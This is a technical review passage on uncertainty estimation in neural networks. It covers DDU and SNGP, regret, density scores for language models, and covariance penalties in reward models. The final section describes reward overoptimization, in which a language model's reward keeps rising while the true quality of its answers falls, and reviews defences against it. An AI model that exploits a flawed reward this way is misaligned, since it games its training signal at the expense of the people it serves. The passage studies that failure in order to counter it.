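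DDU's success at choosing digits to label did not carry over to CIFAR-10 when Paplhám and colleagues tested it. They started with 1,000 labelled images and added 1,000 in each of nine rounds. Average accuracy over the rounds was 83.1% with an ensemble, 73.1% with SNGP and 67.3% with DDU. An ordinary network with randomly chosen images reached 77.6%. Choosing images by softmax entropy instead of density raised the accuracy of DDU's network to only 73.3%, so the choice of score probably explains only part of the shortfall. The rest may come from the network itself, which has to learn from few images.

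### Why DDU keeps density and softmax separate

DDU's Gaussians could also make the predictions, since they give a density for each class. Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax layer because the two jobs have different objectives. The joint log density of a feature vector z and its class y splits into two parts:

log q(y, z) = log q(y | z) + log q(z)

Good class probabilities maximise the first term, and a good density maximises the second. A mixture with one component per class may not be able to maximise both terms.

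Class probabilities do not determine the density, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1. The log odds between them at z are 2z. If the means are −3 and 3 and the variance is 3, the log odds are again 2z, so both models make the same predictions. But at z = 10, the log density is about −42 in the first model and −10 in the second. Both models fit the labels equally well, so DDU fits the density separately.

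### Regret as a direct test

Active learning and OOD detection are indirect tests of epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues propose measuring regret, which is the model's expected loss on an input minus that of the best possible predictor. The best predictor knows the true class probabilities, so its remaining loss is the aleatoric part. With true probabilities p and predicted probabilities q, the regret under the logarithmic loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

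regret = Σ_k p_k ln(p_k / q_k)

Suppose an image is equally likely to be labelled "cat" or "dog", and the model predicts 50% for each. Its expected loss is 0.69, but its regret is zero, since no predictor could do better. A second image is certainly a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 55%. The expected loss is 0.60, and all of it is regret. Rejecting the first image therefore avoids more expected loss, but only the second image shows a gap in the model's knowledge.

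The regret depends on the loss. For the second image, the regret is zero if the loss depends only on the predicted class, because the model still predicts "cat".

Each way of testing uncertainty scores has its own optimal score:

| Task | Optimal score for an input |
|---|---|
| Detect OOD inputs | Density under the OOD source divided by density under the training source |
| Reject predictions with a high expected loss | Aleatoric part plus regret |
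| Reject predictions with a high avoidable loss | Regret |
| Choose one example to label | Expected fall in the retrained model's average loss |

Paplhám and colleagues computed these scores exactly for a regression problem with one input variable, then selected the 20% of inputs with the highest scores for each task. The sets for expected loss and regret shared only 26% of their combined inputs. The set for expected loss shared at most 1% with any of the remaining sets, so a score that was perfect for one task would have failed at another.

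The same problem arises when active learning is used as the test. On seven real image datasets with labels from several people, Paplhám and colleagues compared choosing examples by their true regret with choosing them by standard scores from the same network. The standard scores led to higher accuracy in 79 of 81 comparisons. DDU's performance in active learning, good or poor, is therefore weak evidence of whether it finds regret.

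### How DDU and SNGP rank

Paplhám and colleagues measured regret on photographs using CIFAR-10H, which provides about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They treated the distribution of these labels as the true class probabilities and compared 14 methods. The table shows the results for three, with ranks in brackets. Regret ordering is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one.

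| Measure | DDU | SNGP | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-OOD AUROC | 0.899 (2nd) | 0.816 (12th) | 0.902 (1st) |
| Far-OOD AUROC | 0.935 (1st) | 0.852 (11th) | 0.929 (2nd) |
| Regret ordering, logarithmic loss | 0.438 (5th) | 0.370 (3rd) | 0.478 (8th) |
| Regret ordering, squared error of the probabilities | 0.168 (5th) | 0.238 (11th) | 0.163 (4th) |
| Regret ordering, wrong class | 0.089 (1st) | 0.888 (11th) | 0.347 (6th) |

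Across all 14 methods, the ranking by regret under the logarithmic loss had a correlation of 0.18 with the ranking by near-OOD detection and 0.04 with the ranking by far-OOD detection. Random variation in training does not explain these low correlations, since rankings by regret from different training runs had a correlation of 0.93. Under the other two losses, the correlations with OOD detection were higher, ranging from 0.22 to 0.53. With only 14 methods, however, a correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

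DDU did fairly well on both OOD detection and regret on CIFAR-10H. It did well only on OOD detection on eight other image datasets, which cover subjects such as plankton, tree species and mouse bones. Paplhám and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on the distributions of human labels and used images from the other datasets as novel inputs. DDU had the best average AUROC of 15 methods, 0.921, but came 14th in ordering regret, with an average of 0.949, hardly better than a random ordering. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.793 and came tenth in ordering regret, with 0.553. With one label per training image instead, DDU rose to ninth in ordering regret and SNGP to second.

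Although DDU distinguished the mouse-bone images from other subjects well, with an AUROC of 0.974, its regret ordering on them was 1.18, which is worse than random. Badly estimated covariances may again have contributed, since many of these datasets are small.

The best defence of DDU is that these tests measure regret only on familiar images. DDU was designed to detect novel inputs, such as a photograph of a house number given to a CIFAR-10 model. Regret is undefined for that photograph because none of the CIFAR-10 classes is correct. The regret results therefore do not count against DDU as a detector of novel inputs, but they are a reason not to use its density as a general measure of how much the model has left to learn.

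The reference is also imperfect. Fifty people's labels only estimate the true probabilities, and regret includes errors from poor training or an unsuitable architecture as well as from a lack of data.

### Posterior risk and lucky guesses

Regret has a further drawback as a definition of missing knowledge, because a model that guesses correctly has none. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid this by averaging over every truth that the training data leave plausible. For regression with squared error, epistemic uncertainty is then

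(variance of the plausible true values) + (their mean − the prediction)²

Suppose the data leave two equally plausible true values at some input, 2 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their variance is 4. A model that predicts 6 has zero regret if the true value is 6, but its epistemic uncertainty by this definition is 8, the variance of 4 plus the squared distance of 4 between the prediction and the mean. A model that predicts 4 has an uncertainty of 4, the lowest possible with these data.

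Computing this requires knowing which true functions are plausible, so Wizgall and colleagues generated artificial targets for the inputs of 13 real datasets, using known random functions and known noise. They created 312 tasks by varying the kind of function, the noise and the coverage of the training data. They then used rank correlation to compare the estimates of 17 methods with the correct values.

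The two best methods were a variational Gaussian process and a version of SNGP that also predicts the noise level. SNGP's correlation with the correct epistemic uncertainty was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning without spectral normalization. SNGP and deep kernel learning also differ in their output layers, so Wizgall and colleagues tested spectral normalization separately. It raised the correlation by 0.10 to 0.11 for four methods that compute uncertainty from one network's features, while strong weight decay raised it by at most half as much. Spectral normalization made no difference for ensembles or dropout.

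This is better evidence for spectral normalization than the image experiments provide, but it comes from networks with at most four residual blocks and from tabular data, where distances between inputs may be more meaningful than distances between pixels. The benchmark also favours methods whose assumptions resemble the functions that generated the targets, and some of those functions came from Gaussian processes. However, the best and worst methods were the same for all three kinds of function. The 17 methods did not include DDU, whose class densities do not apply to regression.

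Even SNGP's good estimates detected only some kinds of novelty. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemical measurements of white wines and used red wines as novel inputs. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.976, and an ensemble had 0.968. They then matched the red and white wines by Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which left only unusual combinations of measurements to detect. SNGP's AUROC fell to 0.547, compared with 0.666 for the ensemble. A classifier trained on both colours reached 0.954, so the matched wines could still be told apart by their measurements.

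### Are the two estimates really separate?

If a method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise and fall together, they may measure the same thing. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) raised this concern. According to Paplhám and colleagues, it found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates on standard benchmarks and concluded that they captured the same notion of uncertainty.

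Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be correlated too. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the aleatoric part and the regret was 0.87, because networks make more avoidable errors on images that people also find ambiguous. The two estimates had a correlation of only 0.64 for both DDU and SNGP, but a low correlation does not prove that estimates are good. An evidential network, which predicts a distribution over class probabilities, ranked inputs by regret under the logarithmic loss best of all, even though its two estimates had a correlation of 0.999.

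Wizgall and colleagues, including Mucsányi, reached a more moderate conclusion than the 2024 benchmark. In their artificial tasks, the true noise had a correlation of 0.42 with the variance of the plausible functions. SNGP's two estimates had a correlation of 0.46, only 0.04 too high by that standard. The excess was 0.17 under the full definition of epistemic uncertainty, which also includes the error in the prediction.

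A more practical test is whether combining two estimates works better than using either alone. For each method on CIFAR-10H, Paplhám and colleagues looked for the weighted sum that came closest to the best possible trade-offs between expected loss, regret and the number of inputs accepted. For DDU, combining density with softmax entropy reduced the remaining gap to those trade-offs by 17%, compared with a median of 6% across methods. This supports DDU's use of both scores, but the 17% is a best case because the weights were chosen on the test images.

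### Do these methods answer the wrong question?

In a 2025 position paper, *Supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection*, Li and colleagues question whether a classifier's uncertainty is linked to novelty at all. According to Paplhám and colleagues' summary of part of the argument, a classifier's predictive uncertainty includes label noise, which is unrelated to novelty. Its epistemic uncertainty vanishes as training data accumulate, but the density ratio that defines optimal OOD detection does not.

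If the cat-and-dog classifier described at the start were trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, its weights might be known exactly. A picture of a bird would still be out of distribution, but even a perfect estimate of uncertainty about the weights could not detect it, because no such uncertainty would remain for any input.

This objection applies only partly to density and distance scores, because they do not depend on uncertainty about the weights. A bird whose features lie far from those of every cat and dog keeps a low density however many cats and dogs the network was trained on. But this independence also undermines the claim that density measures epistemic uncertainty, if that means uncertainty about the weights. Density also fails to detect the bird if feature collapse gives it features like those of a cat or dog, and training on more pictures of cats and dogs need not prevent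 this.

Wizgall and colleagues reply more narrowly that OOD detection is a good test of a score meant for OOD detection. By that standard, DDU succeeds on CIFAR-10, but those results are not evidence that its density also predicts errors or measures regret.

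## Language models and reward models

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a new feature vector and turns it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An answer of 200 tokens therefore has 200 feature vectors in each layer, which a detector must combine into one score. The answer belongs to no fixed class, so there are no class means to measure distances from. Fitting a covariance is also harder because developers seldom release the pretraining text of large models.

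As with images, detecting an unfamiliar prompt and detecting a false answer are separate tasks. A model may answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, although neither the question nor the answer is unusual.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adapted the relative Mahalanobis distance to two text generators: PEGASUS, a summarization model fine-tuned on BBC news articles, and a smaller model trained to translate English into French. Both had an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which generates the output.

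"Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models" averages the encoder's last-layer feature vectors over all input tokens and fits a Gaussian to these averages. It fits another Gaussian to the decoder's averages over output tokens. Both could be fit to training data because each model had a known training set for its task. From the distance to each Gaussian, the paper subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian, which it fits to broad web text because there are no classes whose data could be pooled.

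The table compares AUROCs with those of perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own output tokens low probabilities.

| Task | Novel data | Perplexity | Relative distance, input | Relative distance, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.828 | 0.958 |
| Summarization | Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.930 | 0.962 |
| Summarization | Chat conversations | 0.851 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
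| Translation | Medical texts | 0.363 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| Translation | Film subtitles | 0.359 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| Translation | Legal texts | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.355 |

Perplexity was often worse than chance at detecting novel inputs, which means the models were more confident on them than on familiar ones. One common failure may help explain this. Given a CNN article, the summarization model sometimes wrote only "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that can have a high probability whatever the article says.

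The relative distance worked well except on legal texts. These shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well. They came from a different source but were fairly familiar, so flagging them would have helped little.

A logistic regression trained to separate the task's feature vectors from those of web text did even better on CNN and Daily Mail articles, with an AUROC of 0.997 on inputs. But it gave near and far inputs similar scores, while the relative distance placed news from other publishers between BBC articles and conversations. An ensemble baseline did worse than either method.

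### Why novelty is a poor guide to quality

Ren and colleagues also asked people to rate summaries of 100 texts from each of four datasets. The table shows Kendall's rank correlation between each score and these ratings, with signs chosen so that higher is better.

| Score | BBC articles only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
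| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and both distances | 0.235 | 0.422 |

On BBC articles, the distances barely correlated with summary quality. With 100 summaries, even a correlation of 0.053 could easily arise by chance. The correlations rose when the researchers mixed the datasets, probably because the model wrote worse summaries of unfamiliar kinds of text. A score that only identifies Reddit posts can then predict poor summaries without detecting any particular mistake.

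This matches the results for image classifiers, where density detected novel images well but ranked mistakes poorly. It also supports combining the two signals, as Ren and colleagues did. In translation, the correlation with an automatic quality score across all datasets was 0.286 for perplexity and 0.195 for the input distance. Adding the two measures' percentile ranks raised the correlation to 0.361.

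### Token-level distances

Scores of this kind did not carry over well to general-purpose language models. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) also averages the feature vectors of an answer before computing a Mahalanobis distance. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) found that such scores usually ranked answers no better than chance. It therefore computes a distance for each token and then averages the distances.

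Averaging token features before computing the distance can hide deviations, because they can cancel. Suppose two tokens deviate from the mean by 3 and −3 in a direction with a variance of 1. Their average feature vector lies at the mean, so its squared distance is 0, but the average of their squared distances is 9. For a fixed covariance, averaging the squared distances instead adds a term for how widely the tokens are spread around their own average.

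Since the pretraining data are unavailable, Vazhentsev and colleagues fit the mean and covariance to tokens from the model's own correct answers. They collect answers to a set of training prompts and keep those that match the reference answer or agree with it closely enough. A large distance therefore indicates that the tokens are unlike those in correct answers, whether or not similar text appeared in pretraining. Without this selection, performance on two of the datasets was lower by 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale where 0 is random ordering and 1 is perfect ordering.

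Their full method combines the layers in three steps:

1. For each layer, compute the relative distance of every token and average over the answer.
2. Compress the resulting list, which has one number per layer, to ten numbers that capture most of its variation.
3. Train a linear regression to predict answer quality from these numbers and the probability of the whole answer.

The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with eleven datasets. The table gives the results for Llama on the same scale from 0 to 1. The two sampling methods, semantic entropy and SAR, each generate five more answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups, while SAR gives more weight to the most relevant tokens and answers.

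| Dataset | Answer probability | Semantic entropy | SAR | Distances only | Distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.277 | 0.171 | 0.105 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.687 | 0.669 | 0.710 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 0.450 | 0.416 | 0.465 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.582 | 0.466 | 0.440 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
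| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.380 | 0.424 | 0.455 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.405 | 0.220 | 0.284 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The combined score did far better than SAR on mathematics and multiple choice, and about as well on trivia. The distances alone did worse than the plain answer probability on four of these six datasets, and much of the method's success therefore depends on combining the two. The method added 7.6% to the running time, compared with 350% for semantic entropy and 700% for SAR.

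The comparison favours the combined score because it learns from labelled answers to the same kind of question, while the sampling methods need no labels. SAPLMA, a small network trained on one layer's features without distances, also had a better average rank than every sampling method. When Vazhentsev and colleagues left the tested dataset out of training, the combined score's performance on TruthfulQA fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below that of the answer probability. On MMLU, it fell to 0.681 but remained well ahead. A different combination, which uses only the probability when the distance score is low, transferred better, reaching 0.283 on TruthfulQA and 0.770 on MMLU.

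Averaging over tokens can also hide a local mistake. If one wrong date in a 50-token answer has a squared distance 100 higher than the other tokens', the average rises by only 2. Scoring each claim separately reduces this problem. In long answers from Mistral 7B, distances detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.716 for CCP, a score based on the probabilities of the claim's tokens. Combining the two scores gave 0.750.

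More recent evidence is less favourable to single-pass methods. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, using models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Deg and EigV, which both measure agreement among sampled answers, performed best overall. The evidence that density scores can detect unfamiliar text is still strong, but using them to detect false answers depends on having labels from similar tasks and usually on including the answer's probability as well.

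### Covariance from the wrong data

When the pretraining data is unavailable, one option is to use correct answers instead, and another is to use public text that probably resembles the missing data. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) argue in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* that estimating the covariance from such text can be worse than using no covariance at all.

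The method starts from Schmitt and colleagues' gradient score, gᵀΣg. Here g is the gradient of the predicted probability and Σ is the covariance of the weights. Weights appear well determined if the substitute data uses them heavily and uncertain if it rarely uses them, so the score is too low on topics in the substitute data and too high elsewhere.

To test this, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on messages from 20 online newsgroups. They then estimated Σ from one group of topics at a time and compared the resulting scores with those from an estimate using all the topics. When they used only computing messages, the average score relative to the full estimate was almost seven times higher on politics and religion than on computing. Combining groups of topics usually helped, but only 3 of 10 combinations gave relative scores that varied less across topics than those from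 an identity matrix.

The identity matrix treats every weight as equally uncertain and independent of the others, so the score becomes the squared length of the gradient, ‖g‖². Its ranking of messages had a correlation of 0.979 with the full estimate's ranking, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for single topic groups. These figures support the argument but also suggest that the distortion was moderate, since even the worst substitute preserved most of the ranking. A representative sample of the training messages gave more even scores across topics than the identity matrix did, so a covariance is still worth fitting when such a sample exists.

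For generated text, Grünefeld and colleagues take the gradient of the average token probability. This requires a backward pass, but the method was still 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling methods they tested, not counting the time to generate the original answer. The table shows AUROCs for separating correct from incorrect answers, averaged over four language models. The output variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the tokens, where p is a token's probability. P(True) is obtained by prompting the model to judge its own answer.

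| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Output variance | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

On trivia, the gradient norm was close to chance. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be just as settled on a wrong fact as on a right one. The combined score was best on TruthfulQA, but most of its signal came from the output variance, which needs no gradient. Semantic entropy, which relies on sampling, was unusually weak here. It ranked TriviaQA answers well in tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, so this comparison may understate how well sampling methods work. A classifier trained on these scores from three of the models did no better than chance on the fourth.

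The gradient norm is also not an obvious detector of unfamiliar prompts, because the identity matrix contains no information about the training data. For a two-class output layer with features φ, the squared gradient norm is p²(1 − p)²‖φ‖². It is more than 600 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5 for the same feature length, so an unfamiliar prompt that gets a confident prediction can score very low. Grünefeld and colleagues did not test OOD detection, because they consider distance from the training data a different quantity from uncertainty about the weights.

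### Penalizing uncertain rewards

Covariance is easier to use in reward models, because their developers have the data used to train the output layer. A reward model scores a language model's answers during the language model's training. It is usually a language model itself, with an output layer that turns the last feature vector e into a single number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If the two rewards are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

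Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. As training continues, the answers become less like the ones people compared, and the rewards become less reliable. The reward can keep rising while their true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, measure how little the reward model knows about an answer with the square root of the inverse-covariance score from Bayesian regression. One can subtract a multiple of it from the reward:

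penalized reward = r − b √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

M is λI plus the sum of eeᵀ over all answers in the preference data, and b sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, as in the earlier regression example, and b = 1. An answer with features (1, 0) and a reward of 2.0 has a penalty of 0.10, which leaves 1.90. An answer with features (0, 1) and a reward of 2.3 has a penalty of 0.71, which leaves 1.59. The penalty reverses the ranking because the preference data contains far fewer answers like the second one.

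*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty but takes the covariance from the language model's answers before reinforcement learning and measures distance from their mean, which makes the penalty a Mahalanobis distance. It discourages answers unlike those earlier ones, even if the human comparisons include many answers of the new kind.

Zhang and colleagues checked the uncertainty estimate by using a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The uncertainty grew with the gap between the larger model's rewards and the smaller model's. They also trained language models on human preferences and compared the models' answers in pairs, using GPT-4 and human labelling. Their full method, AdvPO, assumes the worst plausible output weights for the average answer instead of for each answer separately, and compares the model's answers with a set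 of reference answers.

| Method | Opponent | Dialogue: won / lost | Reddit summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer | No penalty | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| Penalty on each answer | Penalty from three smaller reward models | 39.5% / 31.0% | 64% / 26% |
| AdvPO | No penalty | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| AdvPO | No penalty, with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |

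The simple penalty helped on both tasks. AdvPO's lead on summaries shrank from 57 points to 16 when the competing method also used reference answers, so the covariance accounts for only part of the original lead. Each model in the ensemble had 3 billion parameters, while the single reward model had 7 billion, so the test does not show that a covariance penalty beats an ensemble of equally large models.

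*RewardUQ* (2026) compares uncertainty estimates from a linear output layer with an inverse-covariance score against those from ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. It scores methods higher for being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. When the features came from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, the linear layer did best in most settings. With features from general-purpose Qwen3 models, it did worse than the methods that also adjust the rest of the network. None of these tests involved reinforcement learning, so they do not show which method best prevents overoptimization.

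Preference data determine only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. *RewardUQ* therefore builds its covariance matrix from the difference between the feature vectors in each pair, but it then computes uncertainty for single answers. Suppose the two answers in each of 100 pairs have features (5, 1) and (5, 0). Every difference is (0, 1), so with λ = 1 the matrix has 1 and 101 on its diagonal. The first answer has an uncertainty of about 5, because the feature it shares with the second never affects a comparison. The difference between the two answers, which is all that matters for choosing between them, has an uncertainty of only about 0.1.

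In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with a model that reads both answers together and predicts the difference in reward. They add SNGP's Gaussian process layer to this model and send pairs whose predictions have high variance to a slower language model that reasons before judging. On the hardest part of one benchmark, a leading conventional reward model chose the better answer only 46.6% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

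The variance was higher on two benchmarks than on data from the training source, and accuracy fell as the variance rose. Sending the most uncertain pairs to the judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number at random, and it also led to better language models after reinforcement learning. These results are direct evidence that the score can identify doubtful comparisons, but Xu and colleagues' system doesn't send low-variance comparisons to the judge, so it still accepts any that are wrong.
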